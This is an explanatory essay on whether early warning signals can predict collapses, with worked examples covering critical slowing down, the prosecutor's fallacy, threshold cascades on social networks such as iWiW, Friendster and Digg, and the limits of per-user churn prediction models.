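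The doubt arises because the rule has no deadline. Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026) argue in *From trends to optimized forecasts* that nobody can measure a prediction's skill unless it has a time limit, because a prediction of collapse at some unspecified date can never be proved wrong. Still, a signal that precedes a crisis about half the time is useful when crises are rare, and seven false alarms in more than a century might be acceptable.

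### Hashtags and students

Evidence on human behaviour is more limited. Kuehn, Martens and Romero (2018), in *Critical Transitions in Social Network Activity*, analyzed some 477 million Twitter messages from the second half of 2009. They counted hourly uses of the hashtags for Halloween, Thanksgiving and Christmas, and computed variance and autocorrelation over sliding 50-hour windows. Both rose before each holiday. For Halloween and Christmas, but not Thanksgiving, the variance also grew at about the rate theory predicts near several kinds of threshold.

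These events were sudden peaks in activity on dates known in advance. People mention Halloween more often in late October because they know it is coming, so the growing fluctuations may only reflect growing interest. Kuehn and colleagues set out to learn whether such patterns can be found in social media data at all, and do not claim that the patterns would reveal an unexpected event.

*Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out* comes closer to the problem of users who leave. It analyzes 1.67 million attempts at mathematics problems by 9,401 students on bettermarks, an online learning platform in Germany and the Netherlands. The researchers tracked six indicators for each student, computed from the student's scores relative to the average for each problem. They counted a warning when an indicator stayed more than two standard deviations from its own earlier average for at least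 two problems in a row. 88.2% of the students showed a warning before they stopped practising.

All 9,401 students in the study had dropped out. The study has no comparison group of students who stayed, so its data can't be used to calculate a false-alarm rate. The same rule could have flagged 10% of the students who stayed, which would make it an excellent warning, or 85%, which would make it almost worthless.

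There are two reasons to expect a high rate. First, a student counted as flagged if any one of the six indicators gave a warning, and autocorrelation alone flagged 51.7%. Second, the researchers required two points in a row to filter out noise, but they computed each indicator from all the student's work so far. Successive values therefore differ little, and one extreme value will often be followed by another.

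The timing of the warnings is also weaker evidence than it seems. Only 0.1% of them fell in the first quarter of the students' records, which the paper treats as a sign that warnings build up towards the end. But the method used a starting window of 50 problems and the average student solved 178, so it could produce few warnings in the first quarter. Warnings also did not keep increasing, with 39.7% in the third quarter and 37.9% in the last.

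Some students had warnings only in the first half of their records. The paper argues that many of these warnings were genuine because scores changed substantially afterwards. Yet 58.9% of those students improved, and fewer than a third of the changes were statistically significant. A teacher trying to prevent dropout needs a signal that distinguishes students in trouble from those about to improve.

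### The prosecutor's fallacy

Studying only cases that ended badly can produce convincing warning signals where none exist. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, compare this mistake to one in a Californian criminal case, *People v. Collins*. A mathematics instructor testified that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the victim's description, and the lower courts convicted a defendant who matched. The state's Supreme Court reversed the decision in 1968. The low probability that an innocent person would match did not make it unlikely that the defendant was innocent, because among millions of people someone innocent may match too.

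Finding rising variance before sudden collapses in historical data does not show that a slow drift towards a threshold caused both. Chance jumps also cause collapses, and a researcher who searches the data for collapses will pick out those cases, however rare they are.

Boettiger and Hastings simulated a population that sustains itself when it is large but dies out once it falls below a certain size. Births and deaths happened at random and conditions never changed, so no threshold was approaching. The population died out by chance in 266 of 1,000 runs. They took 500 observations from before each collapse and measured the trends in variance and autocorrelation. These trends were stronger than in the runs as a whole, and many were strong enough to be mistaken for a warning.

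A chance collapse usually comes from a quick run of bad luck. During that run, each observation is close to the previous one and far from the usual level, which raises both autocorrelation and variance in the last windows before the collapse, even though recovery has not slowed.

Although these populations did collapse, Boettiger and Hastings argue that the signal would have misled anyone who saw it at the time, because most populations that wander partway towards the threshold return. Cutting the record off earlier would remove the false signal, but nobody knows where to cut without knowing the system's normal level, and the cut could also remove a true signal.

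A stricter test fits a model of an approaching fold to each series and checks whether the system is moving towards it. It gave no false warning in any of the 266 runs, because it looks for a more specific pattern than a general rise. The paper cautions that the test is not immune to the problem.

The hashtag and student studies both used cases chosen by outcome, and both found clear signals. The studies of bees, lakes, seizures and the Dow Jones index compared the approach to a collapse with healthy cases or ordinary periods, and found signals that were weak, absent or often false. Wilkat and colleagues suspect that selective data may also explain some of the earlier positive reports on seizures. Researchers studying online services could easily choose cases by outcome too, because famous failures are well documented and forums that recover from a bad month rarely are.

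### Classifiers trained on simulated transitions

The main attempt to improve on the two statistics replaces them with a neural network. Bury, Sujith and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning for early warning signals of tipping points*, started from the fact that systems close to a threshold behave in only a few typical ways. Real collapses are too rare to train a network on, so the researchers simulated them by running a large library of random mathematical models towards three kinds of threshold, one of them the fold. A fourth group of simulations never reached a threshold. The network learned to tell the four groups apart from the part of each series before any transition.

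Such a network can pick up patterns that variance and autocorrelation miss. Near a fold, for example, the pull back to normal is weaker on the side of the collapse, so large deviations become more common on that side. Bury and colleagues tested their network on systems outside its training library, including simulated populations, ancient climate records and a heated air duct like Pavithran and Sujith's. It clearly beat both statistics in six of eight comparisons and did about as well as one or both of them in the other two. It also usually identified the kind of threshold.

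However, the researchers chose the real-world data in these tests because earlier work had already reported slowing in them, so the data were favourable. The network also needs long records. The researchers trained it on series of 500 and 1,500 points, and 500 weekly measurements take nearly ten years to collect. *Predicting discrete-time bifurcations with deep learning* (Bury, Dylewsky and colleagues, 2023) describes a later version that covers five further kinds of transition in systems that change in steps, such as from one heartbeat or breeding season to the next.

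Another classifier, EWSNet, has had an independent test. *Machine learning methods trained on simple models can predict critical transitions*, which introduced it, reported that it classified six of eight climate records correctly, but said that it was not a universal indicator. O'Brien and colleagues then applied it to their lakes, in two versions that differ in whether the training data had a common scale:

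| Version and data | Threshold crossings recognized | Other series recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Unscaled, monthly | 92% | 20% |
| Unscaled, yearly | 88% | 6% |
| Scaled, monthly | 12% | 77% |
| Scaled, yearly | 8% | 97% |

The unscaled version raised an alarm almost every time, and the scaled version almost never did. Informedness is the sum of the two percentages minus 100, so perfect classification scores 100 and guessing scores 0. The four rows score 12, −6, −11 and 5, so neither version had much ability to tell the lakes apart. O’Brien and colleagues point out that they used EWSNet unmodified, while its developers recommend adjusting it to the system being studied. But a general classifier was appealing because it would work without knowledge of the specific system.

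Results since then have been mixed. Du Plessis and colleagues report that classifiers can warn earlier than the traditional statistics, and with fewer errors on data that resemble their training set. On unfamiliar data they remain prone to false alarms. Their performance depends heavily on the healthy examples used in training. A classifier for online services would need examples of holidays, outages, advertising campaigns and viral posts that were not followed by a collapse, or it might treat any of them as the start of one.

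### Products with an optimized metric

None of these studies tested the signals on a commercial product whose metric a company was optimizing. The student study comes closest because it followed people who stopped using an online service. But teachers assigned much of the work on bettermarks, and the researchers tracked students' scores rather than a metric the platform was trying to raise. The Twitter study used data from a commercial platform but counted hashtags around holidays.

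Results from lakes or hives may not carry over to a product that a company keeps changing to optimize a metric, even if its users do behave like a system with a threshold. The theory assumes slow pressure in a consistent direction, but each new ranking rule or notification can shift both the metric's average and its fluctuations, much as handling the sensors seems to have disturbed the hive records. To separate the effects of these changes from a loss of resilience, an analyst would need the date of each one, which the company has but outside researchers usually don't.

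## Departures that set off further departures

The signals tested so far come from totals or averages, such as posts per week or the average temperature of a hive. A social network also has records of who knows whom and who has stopped logging in. These records matter because people use such a site largely for one another's company, so each departure makes it slightly less useful to the friends who stay. If some of those friends leave as a result, their own friends may follow. This chain, called a departure cascade, can empty a site even if most users have no complaint about the product.

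### One threshold out of a hundred

Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) assigns each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person does. His main example was a riot, but he also mentioned people who sit through a boring lecture because too few others have walked out. The same model applies to users leaving a website, where each user leaves once too few friends remain.

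Suppose 100 people use a small site, and each will leave once a certain number of others have left. Their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 leaves first, which prompts the person with threshold 1 to leave. Those two departures prompt the person with threshold 2, and so on until everyone has gone. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only the first person would leave and the other 99 would stay.

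The average threshold is 49.50 in the first group and 49.51 in the second, so the owner could not tell them apart by surveying average opinion. Watching departures would also reveal little. If each step takes a day, one person leaves each site on the first day. In the group that empties, one person leaves every day for 100 days, with no acceleration to alert the owner.

For other sets of thresholds, let $r_t$ be the share of users who have left after step $t$, and let $F(x)$ be the share whose threshold is $x$ or lower. Then

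$$r_{t+1} = F(r_t),$$

and departures stop when $F(r) = r$. Granovetter applied this to a bell-shaped distribution with an average threshold of 25% and varied its standard deviation. Up to about 12.2 percentage points, no more than about 6% of the group ended up acting. Just above that value, nearly everyone did. With one step per week, the formula gives these shares of users gone:

| Standard deviation | Week 1 | Week 3 | Week 5 | Week 7 | Week 9 | Week 10 | Week 11 |
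|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 points | 1.9% | 3.2% | 3.6% | 3.8% | 3.9% | 3.9% | 4.0% |
| 13 points | 2.7% | 5.6% | 8.0% | 11.8% | 23.3% | 44.9% | 93.7% |

On the site that collapses, weekly departures fall from 2.7% of users in week 1 to 1.2% in week 4, then rise again. An analyst could in principle notice the turn about six weeks before half the users have gone. But if the site has 1,000 users, departures rise only from 12 in week 4 to 16 in week 6, a difference that chance could easily produce. The 37 departures in week 8 would be hard to overlook, but by then the site is two weeks from losing almost half its users.

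On a calmer site, the number of departures that one extra departure sets off is also a clue. When the standard deviation of members' thresholds is 10 points, one extra departure leads to about 1.3 departures in total, counting itself. At 12 points, it leads to about 3.6. Because the jump is a fold bifurcation, critical slowing down should precede it if the spread of thresholds widens gradually. If a few new members with unusual thresholds cause the jump, the slowing has no time to develop.

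Chance also affects whether departures spread. Granovetter imagined drawing groups of 100 at random from a population with evenly spread thresholds. About 37% of these groups would contain nobody with threshold 0, and in another 14% the chain would stop after one person. So one site could collapse while another with the same kind of users loses almost nobody.

On a large site, luck may matter less. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated people who follow their thresholds only approximately and can change their minds. With a little of this randomness, someone with a threshold of 2 has a 45% chance of acting at each step when only one other person has acted, so a single gap in the thresholds no longer reliably stops the cascade. They drew thresholds for groups of 100 from Granovetter's bell-shaped distribution at the critical standard deviation.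 About a quarter of the cascades reached nearly everyone when people followed their thresholds strictly, but all of them did within 25 steps when behavior was slightly random. Groups of 1,000 needed only 10 steps, while groups of 10 remained unpredictable.

This would help the owner of a site with millions of users only if the owner knew the distribution of thresholds. Macy and Evtushenko also found a range of distributions in which too few people are willing to go first, so no cascade would start if everyone followed their threshold exactly. In that range, chance decisions by individuals sometimes started a cascade anyway, and the outcome became harder to predict.

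### Why thresholds are hard to observe

A threshold describes what someone would do in a situation that has not yet happened. Granovetter suggested estimating thresholds afterwards from the order in which people acted, relating them to characteristics such as age and education, and using that relationship to predict how other groups would behave. In a test he described, David Dozier estimated the relationship from the adoption of family planning in 18 Korean villages and predicted the outcome in five others. The threshold model predicted far better than standard methods when the characteristics explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, and worse when they explained less. But some of the characteristics could not have been measured before the events, so the test was easier than a real forecast.

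Asking people directly has a different problem, because people who dislike their government tend to hide it while the opposition looks weak. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), the economist Timur Kuran models them as weighing the rewards and punishments for a public stand against the discomfort of misrepresenting their beliefs. In this model, a small rise in visible opposition makes dissent safer, which brings out more people, so a government that seems well supported can fall quickly. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran fled, the CIA judged his position very secure. In the spring of 1978, even Ayatollah Khomeini privately told associates that the Shah would survive.

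Website users rarely risk much by complaining, so the argument applies to them only partly. It fits best for people with a reason to keep quiet, such as video makers who earn their living on a platform and do not want advertisers to know that they may leave. But even a user with nothing to hide, who would leave as soon as three friends did, may still log in every day and look like a satisfied user in the activity figures.

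Kuran also explained why such collapses look inevitable afterwards. Once people feel free to speak, they reveal grievances that observers could not have known, and historians then overestimate how much was visible at the time. Accounts of failed websites are prone to the same mistake, so records from before the failure are especially valuable.

### The collapse of iWiW

The Hungarian social network iWiW started in 2002 and in 2010 had about 3.5 million active users in a country of 10 million people. For *Cascading collapse of online social networks*, Török and Kertész (2018) obtained anonymized data on when each user registered, made each friendship and last logged in, up to 23 January 2013. They treated the last login as the moment of departure.

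From 2007 until August 2010, the number of people leaving each month grew linearly. The researchers' fitted curve implies about 20,000 departures a month by the end of that period, or 0.6% of active users. Departures then grew faster than that trend, accelerated sharply around the end of 2010, and led to the collapse in 2012. The owner closed the site in June 2014.

Some measures changed much earlier than others:

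| Measure | What happened | First sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly departures | Grew steadily, then ever faster | After August 2010 |
| Google searches in Hungary | Facebook overtook iWiW | By September 2010 |
| Friends who left in the week before a user's own exit | Fluctuated around 0.2, then climbed | Late 2010 |
| New users per month | Stayed at 40,000–60,000 from mid-2008 | End of 2011 |
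| Average number of friends per active user | Rose slightly until mid-2011 | None before the decline |

Registrations gave no early warning of the decline. The number of active users kept rising for a few months after searches for Facebook had overtaken those for iWiW. The average number of friends also rose as the site got into trouble, because poorly connected people left first. A manager who watched these three figures could have thought the network was getting stronger.

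Török and Kertész also calculated what share of each user's friends were still active when that user left. Among people with fewer than about 130 friends, the most common share was around 90%, which suggests that they left for reasons of their own. Among people with more friends, it was between 40% and 50%. The researchers concluded that well-connected users stayed until about half of their friends had gone. However, anyone who leaves a shrinking network late will have few active friends left, so the same pattern could appear if well-connected people stayed longer because they liked the site more.

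Other studies of the same network help identify who left early. *Collapse of an online social network* (Lőrincz, Koltai and colleagues, 2019) found that users with many connections were less likely to leave early, as were those whose friends were less likely to know one another. *Do diversity and context collapse kill an online social network?* (Koltai, Lőrincz and colleagues, 2025) followed a sample of about 10,000 users from 2007 to 2012, whose average chance of leaving in a given month was 1.2%. The chance was highest for users whose friends were similar in age and place of residence and did not split into separate groups. People in such close circles may have many other ways to keep in touch. An owner looking for early losses would do better to watch these users than the average user.

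### A model with a two-week delay

Török and Kertész built a simulation to find out whether social influence could explain the speed of the collapse. It has 10,000 users in a random network with many triangles of mutual friends, and it follows these rules:

1. Some users leave for outside reasons, at a rate that grows in proportion to time. This represents the growing appeal of Facebook.
2. Each user has a threshold between 0.3 and 0.7 (0.5 plus or minus 0.2). When the share of friends who are still active falls below it, the user becomes inclined to leave.
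3. Inclined users do not go at once. They leave at random times, after an average delay of $\tau$.
4. Each departure lowers the share of active friends for everyone connected to that user, which may push more people below their thresholds.

The simulation closely matched the number of active users when the delay was set to 14.5 days and the average number of friends to ten. iWiW users had about 220 friends on average, but the researchers argue that only the closest ones influence the decision to leave. A user with ten such friends and a threshold of 0.5 becomes inclined to leave when the sixth one goes.

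The delay affects how much warning is possible. Because of it, people who have decided to leave the simulated site still count as active for about two weeks, so the site looks healthier than it is. Without the delay, or with many more influential friends per user, the site collapses almost instantly once the cascades take hold. Török and Kertész conclude that once cascades dominate, advertising and other efforts to reduce ordinary departures are futile. If that is right, a useful warning has to come while most people are still leaving for their own reasons.

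Without social influence, the simulation's results diverged from the data around the middle of 2010. But this version still assumed that Facebook's pull grew at a constant pace, whereas Facebook's popularity in Hungary began to rise rapidly at the end of 2010. Faster growth in Facebook's pull might therefore explain at least some of the acceleration without any cascade.

### Whether anyone could have named the date

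The most ambitious claim in the study concerns the number of friends who left in the week before a user's own departure. Török and Kertész found that it grew approximately as

$$n(t) \propto (t_c - t)^{-1.25},$$

where $t_c$ is February 2013. This quantity becomes infinite at $t_c$, and they propose that an analyst could use such a curve to determine the date of a collapse beforehand.

However, they fitted the curve to nearly the whole history of the site and did not make a forecast from the data available in, say, 2011. A forecaster would have to estimate the date of the collapse and the exponent together. Suppose an analyst in February 2012 looked back over one year of a perfect curve with exponent 1.25, in which the number had risen by a factor of about 2.4. Using only the values at the start and end of that year, the analyst would predict a collapse 12 months later with the correct exponent,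 about 9 months later with an exponent of 1, and about 22 months later with an exponent of 2. The shape of the curve in between would help narrow this down only if the data were not too noisy.

Some of the steep rise in the final weeks could also come from where the data stop. The records end on 23 January 2013, so someone who logged in on 10 January and planned to return in February would count as having left. It is also unclear what ended in February 2013. Koltai and colleagues report that 30% of users remained after 2012, and the site stayed open for 16 months after its supposed end.

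The earlier rise, from late 2010, is more useful because it came about two years before the fitted end date. But some rise would occur even if users didn't influence each other. If 0.5% of users leave each month for their own reasons, a person with 220 friends can expect to lose about 0.25 of a friend per week, close to iWiW's level of 0.2 in its good years. This number rises as departures become more common. To show that it adds information beyond a plain count of departures, an analyst would have to compare people who left with similar people who stayed during the same week.

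Even that comparison could not fully separate influence from a shared cause. Granovetter quotes the sociologist Max Weber's example of people in a street who all open their umbrellas when it starts to rain. They are responding to the rain, not to one another. Facebook may have been a shared cause of this kind in Hungary. It had games that attracted young people, while iWiW suffered from spam, and Hungarians living abroad urged their friends at home to switch. Friends often share an age group and a circle of acquaintances, so these pressures would reach them at about the same time.

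The cause may not matter much for an early warning. Searches for Facebook overtook searches for iWiW at about the time departures began to accelerate, and the search data was public. But one failed network is not enough to tell how often a site survives after a rival overtakes it in searches.

### Friendster and the k-core

The Internet Archive copied the public data of Friendster, an early American social network, just before it closed in 2011. The copy includes 117 million users and some 2.6 billion links. Garcia, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (2013) used it in *Social Resilience in Online Communities* to study how far departures could spread through such a network.

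The method relies on the k-core, the largest part of a network in which everyone has at least $k$ friends within that part. Finding the 3-core starts with removing everyone who has fewer than three friends. This leaves some of the others with fewer than three, so they are removed too, and the process repeats until everyone left has at least three. A person with 50 friends can drop out if each of those friends has only one other friend, because all 50 leave in the first round.

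Garcia and colleagues assumed that every friend on the site brings a user a benefit $b$, and that using the site has a cost $c$ in effort. A user with $n$ friends stays if

$$bn > c, \quad \text{or} \quad n > \frac{c}{b}.$$

A confusing new design raises $c$, and $b$ falls when friends post less. Either change increases the number of friends a user needs. Once the resulting departures end, the remaining users form the k-core for the new $k$. The researchers defined a network's resilience as the size of this core, so a resilient network keeps most of its users even when each of them needs many friends.

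By this measure, Friendster was much sturdier than Facebook. Facebook and the blogging site LiveJournal would lose 80% of their users if everyone needed about ten friends to stay. Friendster and Orkut, Google's declining social network, would lose that many only if everyone needed more than 60. An analyst who used the measure to predict failure would have ranked the successful networks as more fragile than the unsuccessful ones. The comparison is rough because the Facebook and Orkut data cover only part of each network, but Garcia and colleagues conclude that the pattern of friendships cannot explain which networks survive. The pattern shows how much damage a network would suffer if using it became less worthwhile by a given amount, but not whether that will happen.

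They found a more promising sign among newcomers. For each batch of 100,000 new accounts, they calculated the share that stayed on the weakly connected fringe, outside the 6-core. This share fell to about 30% early in Friendster's history. It peaked again shortly after the site reached 22 million accounts, at about the time its popularity declined in the United States, and passed 50% before the site had 80 million. Total membership was still growing, but new members were not making enough connections to keep them there.

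It is less certain whether anyone could have seen this at the time. The researchers calculated every batch's position from the final copy of the network, so their figures include friendships that people made years after joining. Someone who joined in 2004 had seven years to find friends, while someone who joined in 2010 had one. Later batches would therefore look weaker even if newcomers had always made friends at the same pace. A company could avoid this by counting, for example, how many connections each batch makes in its first 30 days.

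Garcia and colleagues also simulated the decline from 2009 onwards, when Friendster changed its interface, had technical problems and faced competition from Facebook. They raised $k$ by six per month and compared the remaining core with Google searches for the site, which stood in for the unknown number of active users. The two matched closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.972 (1 would be perfect). But they had set the starting point and speed using two points on the decline, so the match helps explain how users may have left but doesn't test whether anyone could have predicted the decline.

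It is unclear in which order Friendster's users left. Removing one k-core after another implies that the network collapsed from the fringe inwards. *The mechanism of collapse of the Friendster network* looks more closely at the change over time and concludes that the collapse began at the centre. A simulation in *Improving the robustness of online social networks* (2019) shows how that could happen. When a central member leaves, the reputation of the members connected to them drops abruptly, which can set off a cascade of departures. The simulated network had only 20 members, so it shows a possible mechanism but cannot establish what happened on a site with millions. If the fringe leaves first, a site's owner should watch newcomers and people with few friends. If the centre leaves first, the loss of a few prominent users may be the only early sign.

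### Digg's redesign

Both studies offer evidence about how departures spread, but neither offers evidence that optimizing a metric started them. iWiW lost to a rival that offered more, and Friendster had technical faults as well as a rival.

Digg, an American news site, is a closer example. Users submitted links and voted for them, and the stories with the most votes reached the front page. Votes were a proxy for what readers found interesting, but according to *Digg's v4 launch*, a memoir by one of the site's engineers, rings of fraudulent voters sold places on the front page. The company's more urgent problem was that a change to Google's search results had halved its monthly traffic just after its first profitable month. Managers hoped that a complete redesign would win the traffic back.

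Digg's new version appeared on 25 August 2010. According to Creative Bloq, it removed the option to vote a story down, let publishers submit their own articles automatically, and reduced the role of the "power users" who had supplied most of the content. The Mary Sue reported figures from the measurement firm Hitwise showing that visits from the United States fell by 26% in the month after the launch. TechRadar's *UK Digg traffic 'down 34%' after redesign* reported a larger fall in Britain.

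The losses probably spread from user to user through the content rather than through friendships. When the power users left, everyone else had less to read and discuss. Top stories regularly drew 3,000 votes under the old version, but under the new one some stories reached the front page with fewer than 100, and the comment section went quiet. Sources agree less about where people went. Internet News' *Digg Dinged for Site Redesign* cites data from the web analytics firm StatCounter showing a mass move to the rival site Reddit on 30 August. Hitwise reported that Reddit's traffic rose by only 2.6% in August, though only the last week of that month followed the launch.

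Digg is still an imperfect example of a collapse through optimization. The company wanted more traffic and lost traffic almost at once, so the proxy never climbed while the site got worse for its users. Technical failures also drove people away. Most pages did not load on the first day, and for about a month engineers had to restart every process every four hours. Nobody can say how many users left because of the design, how many because of the errors and how many because others had gone. TechRadar's *Whatever happened to Digg?* points out that Digg was also losing ground before the launch, with Facebook's Like button spreading across the web and Reddit growing fast.

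The earlier fall in traffic showed that Digg was vulnerable, but nothing in its users' behaviour up to 24 August could have revealed what would happen the next day. The staff, however, did have a warning. The engineer recalls that they were fairly sure the new version was not ready and had little idea whether the servers could carry the load, and that one colleague objected strongly to going ahead. They had no plan for reverting to the old version, and within hours they had wiped it to free its servers for the new one.

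## What churn prediction can and cannot foresee

Companies with detailed user records often try to predict departures one user at a time. A churn model turns each user's recent behaviour into a score, usually an estimated chance of leaving within a set period, and the company may offer discounts or reminders to the users with the highest scores. Adding up the scores gives a reliable forecast of how many users will leave, and so of a mass exit, only if users leave for separate reasons or the model has learned what makes them leave together.

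### Building a churn model

Someone who cancels a subscription leaves a record, but most people who abandon a free app or a shop do so without giving notice. *Game Data Mining Competition on Churn Prediction and Survival Analysis* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2018) reports that only 1% of online players who had been inactive for over a year had deleted their accounts. An analyst therefore has to choose an inactivity rule, the number of days without activity after which a user counts as churned. The analyst also chooses an observation window (the period of behaviour the model may use) and a horizon (the future period it has to predict).

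*A Rolling-Window Framework for Churn Prediction and Behavioral Driver Identification* (Mufti, Hammad and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 days of bookings to predict churn over the next 30 days at an on-demand car wash service with 101,765 customers. A prediction made at the end of 30 November uses a customer's bookings from 1 to 30 November, and the customer counts as churned if they make no booking from 1 to 30 December. The researchers added a new example whenever a customer's bookings changed, which gave them 280,756 examples, 39.5% of them labeled as churned.

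The car wash model used 40 features to describe each example, including recency (days since the last booking), frequency (the number of bookings) and the trend in bookings within the window. Other models also use the variety of a user's activity, such as how many different people a phone customer calls. A learning algorithm searches past examples for combinations of features that preceded churn. The car wash model combined hundreds of decision trees and had an AUC of 0.941 on test data from 2024.

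A model's scores should also be calibrated, meaning that about 2% of the users with a score of 2% leave. AUC doesn't measure calibration, because doubling every score would double the predicted number of departures without changing the AUC. The calibration check should also use later data. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026), a study of models that predict clicks, found that testing on a random sample of the original days understated one model's calibration error on a future day by 38–45%.

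### The inactivity rule sets the date

Olaniyi, Fernández del Río and colleagues (2022), in *User Engagement in Mobile Health Applications*, compared several inactivity rules on the same data. They studied 58,195 users of an app that trains birth attendants in India and Ethiopia, and found that the number of silent days needed to count someone as churned varied more than threefold:

| How to set the rule | India | Ethiopia |
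|---|---|---|
| At most 30% of "churned" users return, and they account for at most 10% of activity | 64 days | 74 days |
| Silence longer than 90% of all users' past gaps | 31 days | 29 days |
| Silence longer than 90% of the user's own past gaps (average) | 19 days | 20 days |

Suppose that many Indian users open the app for the last time on 1 March. The three rules would date their departure to about 4 May, 1 April and 20 March. If an indicator moved on 10 April, an analyst using the 64-day rule could claim that it predicted their departure more than three weeks ahead, although the users had already been gone for over a month.

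A rule that requires a longer silence wrongly flags fewer people who come back, but leaves less chance of persuading anyone to stay. The personal rule adapts to each user's habits, so one user in the study would count as at risk after six days of silence and another only after 29.

Published rules vary even more. *Early Churn Prediction from Large Scale User-Product Interaction Time Series* (2023) uses one week for a fantasy-sports platform, while *ChurnNet* (2026) lists 3, 6 and 12 months as common choices in retail. Accuracy figures from studies that define churn so differently are not directly comparable.

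The rule also delays learning. Lee and colleagues asked for predictions three weeks before a five-week inactivity period, because a game company needs about three weeks to prepare a campaign to keep players. Each prediction therefore takes eight weeks to check, and a model trained today cannot yet learn from outcomes from the last eight weeks.

### Accuracy compared with simple rules

Khan, Manoj and colleagues (2015), in *Behavioral Modeling for Churn Prediction*, analyzed the call and text records of 98,514 prepaid customers of a South Asian mobile operator. They derived 12,914 features from four months of records and predicted who would be completely inactive for the next two months. Their best model was right for 89.4% of customers. But 76.6% of the customers stayed, so predicting "stays" for everyone would have been right 76.6% of the time. (That implies that 23.4% churned, though the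 paper also gives the share as 26%.)

Khan and colleagues found that a rule based on a single feature, predicting churn for everyone who had been inactive on more than 76% of days, was right for 83.9% of customers. Anyone above that threshold had been inactive for at least about 93 days in four months and may already have left, so the rule partly detects past departures. The full model's error rate was about a third lower, at 10.6% compared with 16.1%.

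The customers used to test the model came from the same six months as those used to train it. An event that drove people off the network in the last two months would have affected both groups, so the test could not show how the model would perform after a new event.

Tests on later periods give a better idea of how well a model will predict future churn. The AUC of the car wash model, which was not retrained, fell from 0.941 to 0.911 on data from the following June and July. The AUC of a neural network that processed each customer's history as a sequence fell further, from 0.940 to 0.830. Lee and colleagues trained five models on a month of data from the game *Blade & Soul* and measured their F1 scores. A model's F1 score is high only if most of the players it flags leave and it flags most of those who leave. The five models averaged about 0.45 on other players from the same month, but their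 scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.30 on data from two months later.

Churn models can sometimes stay accurate when a product changes. Lee and colleagues ran a public competition with two test periods, one before and one after a game switched from monthly subscriptions to free play. The winning team scored 0.61 on the first period and 0.63 on the second. However, 30% of the players in each dataset had churned, so the competition tested whether models could identify which players would leave, but not whether they could foresee a rise in the total.

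### How much history a model needs

*How Early Is Early Enough?* (Han, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examines how long a company has to watch new subscribers before it can predict churn. The study used data on about a million subscribers to KKBox, a music streaming service, who faced a renewal decision at least 180 days after joining. About 8.4% of them churned.

| Days of behaviour observed | 0 | 7 | 30 | 60 | 90 | 120 |
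|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.878 | 0.880 | 0.887 | 0.894 | 0.899 | 0.901 |

About nine-tenths of the improvement from behavioural data came by day 90, but the whole improvement was small. Even without that data, the model's inputs included the price, the plan and whether the subscription renewed automatically. Of subscribers with automatic renewal, 1.55% left, compared with 25.9% of those who renewed manually. Behavioural data improved predictions more for the manual renewers, who made up 28% of subscribers but 87% of churners. For this group, AUC rose from 0.63 without behavioural data to 0.71 with 120 days of it.

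How many days of data are enough also depends on the question and the dataset, so there is no general number. When Han and colleagues next asked, at each point, which of the remaining subscribers would leave before day 180, the AUC fell from 0.899 at day 7 to 0.821 at day 45, and recovered only to 0.849 by day 120. It fell because the period left to predict had become shorter and the remaining subscribers were a healthier group, not because the extra data had made the model worse. In data on online students, where background information was almost useless, the AUC was still rising at day 120.

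Contract terms can be good for ranking subscribers by their risk of leaving and still provide no warning of a mass exit, because subscribers' plans and payment methods usually don't change in the months before one.

### Signs that recur

Inactivity is the most consistent early sign of churn. The share of inactive days was the strongest feature in the mobile phone data, and how recently and how often a customer had booked ranked near the top for the car wash. Changes from a customer's own past behavior were also important in both datasets. The trend in bookings was the car wash model's most important feature, and the largest monthly change in incoming calls ranked second for phone customers.

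The evidence that falling variety is a warning sign is weaker. The number of different people a customer called in the latest month was the most useful feature in combination with others. But this feature measures variety in one month, not whether it fell, and customers who make fewer calls usually reach fewer people.

Khan and colleagues also found that text messages from a competitor's network helped predict churn. Some of these messages may have come from friends who had already switched. *The Role of Peer Influence in Churn in Wireless Networks* (2014) found that subscribers were more likely to leave when more of their friends had left.

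### When half the users leave in one month

Suppose a site has a million users, and each has a 2% chance of leaving in any month. If they decide independently, the expected number of departures is 20,000, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.02 \times 0.98} = 140.$$

Nearly every month, the site would lose between 19,600 and 20,400 users.

Now suppose that in one month out of fifty, something happens that makes half the users leave, while in the other months each user's risk is about 1.02%. The long-run average is the same:

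$$\frac{1}{50} \times 50\% + \frac{49}{50} \times 1.02\% \approx 2\%.$$

The site loses about 10,200 users in an ordinary month and 500,000 in a bad one. For simplicity, new users replace those who leave. If users left independently of one another, a loss of 500,000 would be more than 3,400 standard deviations above the average, which is practically impossible.

If bad months occur at random, a company with two years of records has a 62% chance of having none in its data. In that case, its churn model would estimate a risk of about 1% and look well calibrated in every test. More detailed features would not help unless they measured the common cause or something that changes before it does.

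Even the AUC could stay high during the exodus. If the common cause raised everyone's risk without changing the order of users by risk, the model would still rank those who left above those who stayed as well as before, but it would underestimate the total number of departures by a factor of 49.

Real shocks are usually smaller. In September 2025, Disney suspended the talk-show host Jimmy Kimmel for six days, and some viewers threatened to boycott its streaming services. According to estimates in TheWrap's *Disney+ and Hulu Cancellation Rates Doubled Amid Jimmy Kimmel Suspension Saga*, monthly churn rose from 4% to 8% at Disney+ and from 5% to 10% at Hulu. Disney+ had about 3 million cancellations that month, up from a recent average of 1.2 million. If subscribers had decided independently, the monthly total would typically have differed from that average by only about 1,100 by chance.

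StreamTV Insider's *Did the Kimmel kerfuffle cause Disney+, Hulu churn to double?* notes that churn at Disney+ and Hulu had been fairly steady for a year. It also notes that churn rose at most other major services that month, and suggests price increases, the football season and new competitors as possible reasons. The cause is therefore uncertain, but every proposed explanation would have affected many subscribers at once. Disney+ also had 2.18 million sign-ups that month, some perhaps from people who had cancelled and come back. An insider told TheWrap that the churn estimates were higher than Disney's own figures.

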